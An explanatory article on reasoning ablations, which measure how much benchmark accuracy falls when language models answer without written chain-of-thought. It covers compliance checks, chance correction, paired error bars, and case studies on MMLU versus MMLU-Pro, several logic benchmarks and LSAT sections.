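# Testing whether a logic benchmark measures reasoning by telling models not to reason

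## How the test works: removing reasoning and reading the drop

A logic benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that measures how well a language model draws conclusions from stated premises. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Developers often present a high score as evidence that a model can reason, but a model may also get a question right because it remembers the answer or because the wording gives it away. One check is to run the same model on the same questions with its reasoning removed or suppressed, and measure how far accuracy falls. This check is a reasoning ablation, since an ablation in machine learning is the removal of one component to find out what it contributed.

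*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reviews several of the better-known logic benchmarks. RuleTaker contains questions that take varying numbers of steps to answer from a list of facts and rules, and ProofWriter adds the proofs. LogiQA consists of expert-written questions about short passages. FOLIO pairs ordinary English premises with a translation into formal logic, so software can confirm the answer. Many of these sets vary several things at once (vocabulary, number of steps, world knowledge, irrelevant detail), so it is hard to tell from the score alone what was easy or difficult for a model.

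### Three routes to a right answer

An example item has two premises, "All whales are mammals" and "No mammal breathes through gills," followed by the question "Does it follow that no whale breathes through gills?" The answer space (the set of permitted answers) is yes or no, and the right answer is yes.

A model can deduce that whales don't breathe through gills from the premises that whales are mammals and that no mammals breathe through gills. The same deduction would work equally well for invented animals. A model can also use prior knowledge, meaning facts or whole answers recalled from training without using the premises. For example, it may have learned that whales breathe air from one of the many web pages that mention it. Or it can use a shortcut, a cue in the question or options that predicts the answer without the intended inference. For example, "yes" may be correct for most items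 in the set, or items with "no" in both a premise and the conclusion may usually be valid.

With a small change to the question, deduction and prior knowledge give different answers. If all whales are mammals and some mammals live in the sea, does it follow that some whales live in the sea? Prior knowledge gives "yes" because the conclusion is true, but the correct deduction is "no", since both premises would still hold in a world where seals lived in the sea and whales lived on land. Language models do make this mistake. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews the evidence for such content effects, including an experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which models tended to judge plausible conclusions valid regardless of the logic.

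Benchmark designers can guard against this in advance. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers built a set of 960 syllogisms (short arguments like the two above), divided equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. A model that went by believability alone would score 50%, no better than chance. Designers can also use ProntoQA, a program that generates new true-or-false questions. Each question requires one or more applications of modus ponens, the rule that "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P". *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) explains that the tester can choose the number of steps, add irrelevant statements, and make the premises false in the real world so that stored facts don't help.

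*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, uses slightly different categories. It defines memorization as reproducing, nearly word for word, a text the model has seen before. Comprehension is answering through learned associations that still hold when the question is paraphrased. One example question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and offers "populated areas" as an option. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the earlier steps turned up. Prior knowledge, as used above, covers memorization and the factual part of comprehension, and a shortcut is an association between a question's wording and its answer key.

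Which route a model takes is hard to judge from the question alone. Nwadike and colleagues say that neither memorization nor comprehension could solve a LogiQA item about a preschool programme, but they judge this by reading the item and do not test a model on it. They also list ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, among the benchmarks that require search, yet use a ReClor question as an example of comprehension. The route also depends on what the model has seen before. In their illustration, a model that has seen three grade-school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may solve the next one through familiarity. A benchmark could therefore measure reasoning in one model and familiarity in another, which is a good reason to run an experiment.

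### Written reasoning and three ways to remove it

The experiment removes the reasoning that a model writes out as text. Chain-of-thought is reasoning written before the final answer, and models originally produced it because someone prompted them with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Many recent models also have a built-in thinking mode, in which they write a separate reasoning trace before replying. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the model using this trace to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail.

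There is a theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to matter. A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike and colleagues draw on results by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that one such pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose number of sequential steps grows with the size of the problem. Writing removes this limit because the model can store partial results in its text and read them back as input. A ban on writing therefore restricts the number of sequential steps the model can carry out, but a short item, such as a two-step inference about whales, may well fit inside one pass.

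Evaluators usually ban reasoning in one of three ways. The simplest is an instruction. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, used the sentence "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." An answer obtained by instruction alone, which leaves the model free to write more, is a requested direct answer. The second way is to turn off thinking mode in the interface. The third is to write the opening of the answer and let the model continue. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, opened the box in which the final answer belongs and stopped the model after at most 16 further tokens on most of their benchmarks. An answer that the evaluator begins and cuts off after a few words is a forced direct answer.

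Lei and colleagues show how each method changes Qwen3-32B's response to a single question. The model has to pick the area of a rectangle from four options, given that the rectangle is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking mode on, the model worked through the algebra in a separate trace and then answered C, which is 50. When the researchers turned thinking mode off and changed nothing else, it did the algebra in the reply, so the switch removed the trace but not the reasoning. The model wrote only the letter when they added the instruction not to reason, and also when they began the reply with "The answer is". On a version of the question without options, it wrote out the algebra even under the instruction.

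Some of these methods no longer work on the strongest current models. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject requests to disable thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts such requests, as does Claude Haiku 5.5 except at its two highest effort settings. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" but no "none", although OpenAI still offers "none" on GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Google Cloud documentation, thinking cannot be switched off for at least some Gemini 3 models. Starting the answer for the model can also fail. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error in this case, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The remaining method is to tell the model not to reason, but this can shorten the visible reply while the thinking mode continues to run.

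The evaluator therefore needs a compliance check to confirm that the model stopped writing out its reasoning. This can be a simple token count, since a two-token reply has no room for an argument. If the reasoning trace is hidden, the evaluator can at least check whether one exists. Anthropic's newer models leave the trace's text blank by default, but the response still contains a thinking block if the model used one.

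### The drop and the contrast

For a benchmark B, let A_reason(B) be a model's accuracy with reasoning and A_direct(B) its accuracy when it answers directly. The drop is

D(B) = A_reason(B) − A_direct(B),

in percentage points. It is positive when removing reasoning hurts and negative when removing reasoning helps. Papers on prompting usually approach the same number from the other side and call it the gain from chain-of-thought.

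The drop in accuracy means little on its own. If a model scores 20 points lower on a logic benchmark when told not to reason, the questions may require deduction, or the model may do that much worse on nearly anything, including trivia, when it can't restate the question and write down what it knows. A 3-point drop is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have kept reasoning despite the instruction, or may have scored only slightly above guessing to begin with.

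This is why the check needs a second benchmark. The quantity of interest is then the contrast,

D(B1) − D(B2),

and whatever the ablation does equally to both benchmarks cancels in the subtraction. The choice of B2 fixes what the contrast can show. If B2 asks for plain facts, a logic benchmark that deserves its name ought to fall further. If B2 is multi-step arithmetic, where written working plainly helps, the logic benchmark ought to fall by something comparable. Ideally the two would share an answer space, a typical question length and a starting accuracy, and differ only in how much reasoning they require. Real pairs rarely come that close.

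Differences in answer space call for a correction. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing among the answer options, and it sets the height from which a model can fall. *FactoryBench* (2026) has a plain illustration: a score of 0.5 demonstrates nothing where the chance level is 1/2, but is better than guessing where it is 1/4. A standard adjustment, used in *MuseBench* (2026), replaces raw accuracy a with

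(a − c) / (1 − c),

where c is the chance level. Random guessing then scores 0 on average and a perfect record scores 1. The share of above-chance accuracy that a model loses when its reasoning goes is D(B) divided by A_reason(B) − c.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 500 items from each of two benchmarks, once with reasoning and once without. An item is "lost" if the model gets it right with reasoning and wrong without it, and "gained" if the reverse is true.

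| | B1 (three options) | B2 (four options) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 60% | 75% |
| Items lost | 160 | 60 |
| Items gained | 10 | 35 |
| Drop | 30 points | 5 points |
| Chance level | 33.3% | 25% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 53% | 9% |
| Paired standard error of the drop | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

On B1 the net loss is 150 items out of 500, or 30 points. The model started 56.7 points above chance, so it lost about 53% of that margin (30/56.7). On B2 the net loss is 25 items, or 5 points, which is about 9% of the initial 55-point margin. B1 shows the larger drop with or without the correction for chance, but the correction can change the comparison when one of the benchmarks starts close to its chance level.

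How much of this could be luck in the choice of questions? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question, since the same questions appear in both conditions. (He writes about comparing two models; here one model in two conditions takes their place.) Give each lost item the value +1, each gained item −1 and every other item 0. The mean of these values is the drop, their variance is the share of items that changed minus the square of the drop, and the standard error is the square root of that variance divided by the number of items. For B1 this gives

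√((170/500 − 0.30²) / 500) = √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. For B2 the variance is 95/500 − 0.05² = 0.1875 and the standard error comes to 1.9 points. If an analyst ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as unrelated samples, both figures would be about 2.6.

The contrast is 30 − 5 = 25 points. Because the two benchmarks contain different questions, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the contrast is √(2.2² + 1.9²), or about 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 19 to 31 points.

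On B2, 95 of the 500 items changed between right and wrong, although the net change was only 25. Some of these changes would probably appear even if the evaluator ran the same condition twice, since models often sample their answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise in the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from random answers. Questions that share a passage or a set of premises also add uncertainty, because models tend to get them right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. For one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

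Uniform guessing can also be too low a baseline, because when some answers are more common than others, a model can beat it by always giving the most common one. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about images, the lowest score on one type of question was 18.0%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.5%. Suppose that one option were correct for half of the items on B1. A model could then score 50% without reasoning, and the fall from 90% to 60% would remove 30 of the 40 points above that level, or 75%.

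### What the inference assumes

The contrast of 25 points shows that B1 depends more on reasoning than B2 only if the instruction stops the models from reasoning, does so equally well on both benchmarks, and changes nothing else. The interval from 19 to 31 reflects only uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the sets, not uncertainty about these assumptions.

The test assumes that the model follows the instruction not to reason, but published studies often do nothing to ensure this. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 comparisons between a prompting strategy and a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. If it does, the "direct" score includes some of the benefit of reasoning, and the measured drop is too small.

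Unequal compliance is worse for the contrast, since it does not cancel. Suppose that removing reasoning completely would lower scores by 30 points on both benchmarks. The model complies on every B1 item but keeps reasoning on 80% of B2 items, where its answers are as good as before. The measured drop is then 30 points on B1 but 20% of that, or 6 points, on B2. The contrast is 24 points, almost exactly the figure in the worked example, even though both benchmarks depend equally on reasoning. This is a realistic worry for pairs with different answer spaces, because models are most likely to keep reasoning despite the instruction when the items offer no answer options.

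Telling a model not to reason can also affect unrelated things, such as the format of its answer. Ariel and colleagues asked every model to put its final answer in a marked box. When they requested direct answers to grade-school mathematics questions, one large Qwen model left the box out of 31,129 of its 38,251 replies. Scoring only boxed answers would count all of those replies as wrong and produce an enormous drop, so they also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Forcing a direct answer, by beginning the model's reply and cutting it short, solves the compliance problem but can change how the model answers. They conclude that neither requested nor forced direct answers isolate the effect of reasoning.

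### Which reasoning the test removes

Even if all three assumptions hold, "reasoning" can mean three different things. It can mean written steps, which Nwadike and colleagues call externalized reasoning. It can mean multi-step computation of any kind, including latent reasoning, which happens inside the network and leaves no written steps. It can also mean valid inference, in which each step follows from what came before. People who call something a logic benchmark generally have valid inference in mind. A reasoning ablation directly manipulates only the written steps, so any conclusion about the other two requires a further inference.

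The ProntoQA experiments of McGinness and Baumgartner show how far the senses of "reasoning" can diverge. They used the hardest settings, with irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world, so stored facts should have been useless or misleading. In December 2023, GPT-4, given no particular strategy, replied with an average of 1.8 tokens, usually just "True" or "False", and was right 83% of the time, where guessing would yield 50%. The model may have carried out the deduction internally, or it may have found some regularity in how the program builds its questions; accuracy alone doesn't show which. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, it wrote about 120 tokens and scored 75%. The drop from removing reasoning is therefore −8 points, which is within the spread between trials. It would be at least premature to take this as proof that the questions involve no reasoning.

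A large drop shows that the written text helped, but not that it was a sound argument. McGinness and Baumgartner also compared the models' written steps with the correct proofs, and found only a low positive correlation between correct reasoning and correct conclusions. Nwadike and colleagues therefore ask for two further measurements, faithfulness and validity. Faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect what the model relied on. An evaluator can test this by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. Validity is whether the steps are correct, which a proof checker can decide in formal domains. Neither measurement applies to the items that a model still gets right after the ablation. Premise removal tests those more directly. The evaluator asks the question without the premises needed to deduce the answer, and a model that still answers correctly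 cannot have deduced it from them.

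## MMLU against MMLU-Pro, and a comparison across many kinds of task

In 2024 two groups measured the drop on thousands of questions and treated it as a property of the benchmark. One group had built MMLU-Pro and wanted to show that it requires more reasoning than MMLU. The other wanted to learn which kinds of task benefit from chain-of-thought. The models they tested are out of date, but their figures are detailed enough to trace where a difference between two drops comes from.

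### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options per question. By mid-2024 the leading models all scored around 87%, so it was hard to tell them apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro to replace it. They suspected that most MMLU questions called for knowledge more than reasoning, and that three wrong options were too few to keep models from finding shortcuts.

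To build MMLU-Pro, eight small open models were given the MMLU questions, and every question that more than four of them got right was discarded. This removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions, including 57% of those in history and 55% in psychology, but only 16% in mathematics. Another 5,222 questions came from a website of worked science problems, TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem) and SciBench (college science exams). GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring most questions up to ten options, and experts removed faulty questions and options. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 57% of them from MMLU.

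Wang and colleagues then ran five models on both tests, with chain-of-thought and with direct answers. Accuracies are percentages and drops are percentage points.

| Model | Drop on MMLU | Drop on MMLU-Pro | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 19.1 | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.2 | 15.3 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
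| Phi-3-medium | 1.4 | 8.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | 3.9 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | −3.6 | 6.7 | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

They concluded that MMLU-Pro tests deeper and more complex reasoning. The drop is reliably larger on MMLU-Pro for all five models, by 6.8 to 17.6 points. With this many questions, the standard error of that difference for GPT-4o is only about 0.7 points, even ignoring the pairing. But the two tests differ in at least four ways (number of options, difficulty, subject matter and amount of calculation), any of which might produce a larger drop.

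The number of answer options does not explain the difference between the drops on the two benchmarks. Chance is 25% on MMLU and about 11% on MMLU-Pro, where some questions have fewer than ten options. GPT-4o loses 2% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 31% on MMLU-Pro. Correcting for chance does change the comparison between models. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-7B drops 6.7 points and GPT-4o drops 19.1, but Gemma-7B starts with a much smaller margin over chance, so it loses 29% of that margin, close to GPT-4o's 31%.

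MMLU-Pro's extra options also seem to have added shortcuts instead of removing them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a classifier trained to pick the right option without seeing the question succeeds on 41% of MMLU-Pro, significantly more than on MMLU. This doesn't prove that the test is flawed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that models can reach such results by unproblematic strategies as well as shallow ones. Either way, cues in the options should help models answer directly, which would make the drop smaller.

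Difficulty matters because a model that already gets most questions right has little left to gain. GPT-4o got 87.2% of MMLU right without reasoning, so reasoning could have added at most 12.8 points. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had room to gain more than 30 points on MMLU and scored lower with reasoning than without it.

That leaves subject matter and calculation, which changed together. Mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering make up 15% of the original MMLU questions and 39% of MMLU-Pro. In a typical worked example from Wang and colleagues' physics prompt, the solver must find the magnification of a telescope with two lenses 100 cm apart and an eyepiece with a focal length of 20 cm. The solver has to know that the focal lengths add up to the separation and that their ratio is the magnification, then compute 100 − 20 = 80 and 80/20 = 4.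 A model that can recall both facts may still fail if it has to give the answer immediately.

Knowledge remains a large part of MMLU-Pro as well. When experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors on the test, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

### Which tasks benefit from written reasoning

In *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected the difference in accuracy between chain-of-thought and direct answers for as many tasks as they could. They searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found 110 that compared the two methods on the same model and data. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic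 tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across all other categories together, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

They also ran 14 models themselves, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. The average drop was 27.6 points in mathematics, 10.9 in symbolic reasoning, 4.2 in knowledge, 2.0 in soft reasoning and 0.9 in common sense. Soft reasoning is their term for inference from ordinary language that goes beyond simple common sense. They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. The question of where on a river one could hold a cup to catch water on a sunny day takes some thought, but it is not symbolic.

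To check that direct answers were short, the researchers recorded how many characters into each reply the answer began. They report that direct answers began within the first 60 characters on average, whereas answers after chain-of-thought typically began several hundred characters in. Their data include one exception, an average of 70 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answers on FOLIO. This is a better compliance check than many studies have, but a low average doesn't rule out a minority of long replies. On GSM8K-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, Mistral 7B's direct answers began at character 57 on average, while those of most other models began before character 15. Mistral may well have written out some of its sums, in which case its true drop was larger.

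### The equals sign

The 20 datasets included both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and they showed the same contrast as before. GPT-4o's score dropped by 4.1 points on MMLU and 17.1 on MMLU-Pro. To find out which questions were responsible, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words of a question and its chain-of-thought, whether reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The classifier led them to a single feature, whether the question or the response contained an equals sign, and it predicted no better than that feature alone.

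They reported the share of each model's drop that came from questions with an equals sign. The median share was 89% on MMLU-Pro and 62% on MMLU, where it varied widely, from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 94% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Qwen 2 7B. The following breakdown averages their figures over the 14 models.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with an equals sign | 10% | 42% |
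| Drop on those questions | 21 points | 25 points |
| Drop on all other questions | 2 points | 2 points |
| Overall drop | 3.6 points | 11.7 points |

The drop on questions with equations is about the same in the two tests, and so is the drop on questions without them. But the proportion of questions with equations is four times as high in MMLU-Pro. If MMLU had the same proportion as MMLU-Pro and kept its own two drops, its overall drop would be almost 10 points. So MMLU-Pro does depend more on written working, as Wang and colleagues found, but mainly because more of its questions involve equations. On the 58% of its questions that don't, there is almost no sign that it requires more reasoning than MMLU does.

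The equals sign is a crude marker. It depends partly on the model's output, so a question can be put in the mathematical group because the model wrote its solution as equations. Setting up the right equation can also take inference, and the 2-point drop on the other questions doesn't rule out latent reasoning there. A cleaner comparison would ask each of the 6,810 MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro twice, once with the original four options and once with ten.

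### Planning and execution

To find out why equations make such a difference, Sprague and colleagues split solving a symbolic problem into two stages. Planning means translating the question into a formal specification, which is a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. Execution means working out the answer from that specification. They had the model write a plan and then either answer at once, execute the plan in written steps, or pass it to software (a Python interpreter for mathematics, an automated theorem prover for logic). These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 70B, with worked examples in every prompt.

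| | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then software | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a plan alone raised the model's accuracy by only 3 points, and writing out the execution raised it by another 52. The model could evidently identify the calculations needed but could not do them without writing out the steps.

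GSM8K-Hard is a clearer example. It replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones and changes little else, so the problems require the same inferences. The model's accuracy when answering directly still fell from 39.1% to 12.8%, because it had nowhere to keep intermediate results while it worked through the digits. It made many errors even with written steps, which is presumably why accuracy was 20 points higher with the Python interpreter.

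Most of this model's 35-point drop on GSM8K-Hard comes from lost bookkeeping, though an evaluator who saw only the drop might take it as evidence of demanding inference. Conversely, MuSiQue questions require several inferences to combine facts from a text but very little bookkeeping, and the average drop over the 14 models was −1.2 points.

In logic the two are harder to separate, because execution is the deduction itself. Once the premises of a ContextHub item are in formal notation, the solver only has to apply the rules, which is what a logic benchmark is supposed to measure. Llama 3.1 70B gained 3.5 points from the plan and a further 12 from written execution, and the theorem prover added 26 more. But a long deduction is also partly bookkeeping. Although each application of modus ponens is trivial, a chain of five requires the solver to keep track of four intermediate conclusions. A large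 drop without written reasoning shows that the model needed the text to store such conclusions, but not that any single inference was hard.

The evidence from logic is also thinner than the evidence from mathematics. On FOLIO, all five methods scored within 5 points of each other. The theorem prover couldn't run 17% of the model's formulas, and the researchers substituted random guesses for those. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ContextHub, the plan alone raised accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%. At least part of that improvement may come from correcting a bias in how the model chose labels, because 23.0% is well below the 33% that guessing among "true", "false" and "neither" would give.

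### The drop on each logic benchmark

The table below gives averages over all 14 models, without worked examples in the prompt. The ContextHub items express logical rules in everyday language. In deductive items the solver works out what follows from the facts, and in abductive items the solver works back from an outcome to its cause. Level 2 items are more complex than level 1 items. The analytical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, consists of puzzles such as scheduling six students' reports over three days under a list of conditions.

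| Benchmark | Chance | With reasoning | Direct | Drop | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 33% | 64.7% | 58.1% | 6.5 | 21% |
| ContextHub, deductive, level 1 | 33% | 53.0% | 41.3% | 11.8 | 60% |
| ContextHub, deductive, level 2 | 33% | 49.6% | 40.3% | 9.3 | 57% |
| ContextHub, abductive, level 1 | 33% | 56.7% | 44.3% | 12.4 | 53% |
| ContextHub, abductive, level 2 | 33% | 46.6% | 37.2% | 9.5 | 71% |
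| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 20% | 28.0% | 25.9% | 2.1 | 26% |

The size of the drop doesn't measure how much deduction a benchmark requires. The LSAT puzzles require some of the most deduction but show the smallest drop, because these models could barely solve them even with reasoning, so their scores had almost no room to fall. Low scores probably also explain why the drop is smaller on the harder level of ContextHub than on the easier one. They don't explain the result on FOLIO, where models scored well above chance with reasoning and kept about four fifths of that margin without writing out any reasoning. As with GPT-4 on ProntoQA, accuracy alone doesn't show how they did it.

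Some of the drops behind these averages also have little to do with reasoning. Llama 2 7B scored 8.3% on level 1 deductive items when it answered directly and 47.7% with chain-of-thought. A model that had only lost its ability to reason would still score about 33% by guessing, so about 25 of those 39 points need another explanation, most likely a preference for the wrong label. GPT-4o had the largest drop on FOLIO, 17.2 points, but the scoring software could not find an answer in 12.3% of its direct replies. If those replies counted as wrong but would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, the true drop was about 8 points.

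The size of the drop can also depend heavily on the prompt. Sprague and colleagues repeated the comparison with worked examples and found that reasoning helped on the same datasets, with one exception. On level 1 deductive items, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a drop of 8.8 points without examples. With three worked examples in each prompt, its accuracy with reasoning rose to 89.3% and the drop grew to 39.5 points. The exception was a set of puzzles about assigning people to teams, from the MuSR benchmark. The same model went from scoring 6.4 points higher without reasoning to scoring 35.6 points lower once the prompt included a single worked example. The researchers think the example made clear how to get from the facts to a final answer.

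### What later studies add

The broad pattern also held in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), which tested two older small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. Their direct answers were about one token long. The largest drops were again in arithmetic, up to 87 points. The results also allow a comparison between bookkeeping and inference within one family of tasks.

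In the shuffled-objects task, several people swap items in pairs and the solver must say who ends up with what. In the logical deduction task, the solver works out the order of several objects from clues. The shuffled-objects task requires simpler inferences, since each swap is trivial to follow, but scores on it fell much further when models answered without written steps. They fell by 29 to 64 points, depending on the model and the number of objects, and direct answers were close to chance. Scores on logical deduction fell by 2 to 23 points. With seven objects to put in order, Qwen scored 52% with written steps and 50% without, while guessing would yield 14%.

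The theoretical paper *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) offers one reason. It models reasoning as a chain of states and finds that writing out steps helps most, compared with answering directly, when every step applies the same rule. A series of swaps fits that description better than a set of varied clues.

The pattern is somewhat different for questions about images. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without chain-of-thought for 14 models. Chain-of-thought raised scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 2.9 in science and 4.9 on questions that involve several images, but lowered scores by 4.8 points for counting objects and 4.6 for locating them. In logical reasoning, it tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. More than 80% of the logic errors they examined came from faulty reasoning about what was in the picture, which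 longer written reasoning does little to fix.

The drop on a given benchmark also shrinks as models improve. GPT-4o lost 37 points on GSM8K when Sprague and colleagues asked it for direct answers. In late 2026 Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on 100 GSM8K questions with its reasoning mode off, and it lost only 6.1 points when they forced direct answers. Either the newer model does most of this arithmetic without writing it down, or it has memorized answers from a test that has been public for years.

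## The LSAT: logical reasoning questions against reading comprehension questions

MMLU and MMLU-Pro differ in so many ways that explaining their different drops took a breakdown by question. The LSAT's logical reasoning and reading comprehension sections are a closer match because they belong to the same exam. The first has short arguments to analyse, and the second has questions about longer passages. Ku (2026) measured the drop on each in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. Every question has five options, so chance is 20% in both sections. The logical reasoning section should show the larger drop.

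The two question types aren't perfectly matched. In *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of exam questions that includes LSATs from 1991 to 2016, reading questions average 581 tokens and logical reasoning questions 178. Reading questions can also require inference, and logical reasoning questions require careful reading. In one of Ku's logical reasoning questions, a researcher disputes the claim that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government other than China's to issue paper currency, because New France had paid its soldiers in playing cards in 1685. The solver has to pick the missing assumption, that the cards were made of paper. That takes an inference, but not the tracking of intermediate results that a long sum requires.

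Ku used two sets of LSAT questions. The newer set has 77 questions (50 logical reasoning, 27 reading comprehension) from the April 2025 test, which was given after the training cutoffs of all eight models in the study. The older set has 1,037 questions (633 logical reasoning, 404 reading comprehension) from ten earlier tests. With thinking mode on, Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 newer questions correctly. For the ablation, Ku turned thinking off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that let users turn it off.

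### The drops by section

Lost items are those that the model gets right only with thinking, and gained items only without.

| Questions | Model and section | Thinking on | Thinking off | Drop | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | GPT-5, logical reasoning | 98.0 | 92.0 | 6.0 | 3 | 0 | .25 |
| New | GPT-5, reading | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New | Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 98.0 | 88.0 | 10.0 | 5 | 0 | .062 |
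| New | Claude Opus 4, reading | 100.0 | 96.3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Older | GPT-5, logical reasoning | 99.1 | 95.3 | 3.8 | 26 | 2 | <.001 |
| Older | GPT-5, reading | 98.5 | 95.8 | 2.7 | 12 | 1 | .003 |
| Older | Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 97.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 | 28 | 3 | <.001 |
| Older | Claude Opus 4, reading | 97.8 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the lost and gained items. If thinking made no difference, each would be equally likely to be lost or gained, like a coin toss. Claude Opus 4 lost five logical reasoning questions on the new test and gained none. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about .062. For GPT-5's three losses, it is 2 × (1/2)³, or .25.

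Even with no gains, a model has to lose at least six questions to get below the usual threshold of .05. Six losses would be a drop of 12 percentage points on the 50 logical reasoning questions and 22 on the 27 reading questions, so the new test could hardly have detected a realistic drop in reading. Claude Opus 4 does get below the threshold when both sections are combined, with six losses and no gains (p = .031), but the combined result doesn't show whether the sections differ.

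Ku reports that removing thinking lowers accuracy by up to 8 points, "predominantly in logical reasoning". On the new test, five of Claude Opus 4's six losses were in logical reasoning. But that section has 50 of the 77 questions, so about four of the six losses would fall there if the section made no difference. For GPT-5, three of the four losses were in logical reasoning, compared with an expected 2.6.

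Claude Opus 4's thinking-on score of 98% may also have been high by chance. In a separate run with thinking on, its first answers to the same 50 questions were right 90% of the time, which would make the drop 2 points instead of 10. A small model in the study, a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gives even more reason for caution about results from only 50 questions. Its score on them rose from 46% to 66% under a different prompt, and the differences between prompts were statistically significant, but on the 633 older questions it scored 57.0% with both prompts.

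The older questions are more informative. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4's score drops 3.7 points more on logical reasoning than on reading comprehension, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 5.9. For GPT-5 the difference is 1.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.4. Both intervals would be somewhat wider if they allowed for reading questions that share a passage. The evidence that logical reasoning depends more on thinking therefore comes only from Claude Opus 4. The differences are similar when the thinking-on scores come from Ku's separate run, at 4.0 points for Claude Opus 4 and 1.0 for GPT-5.

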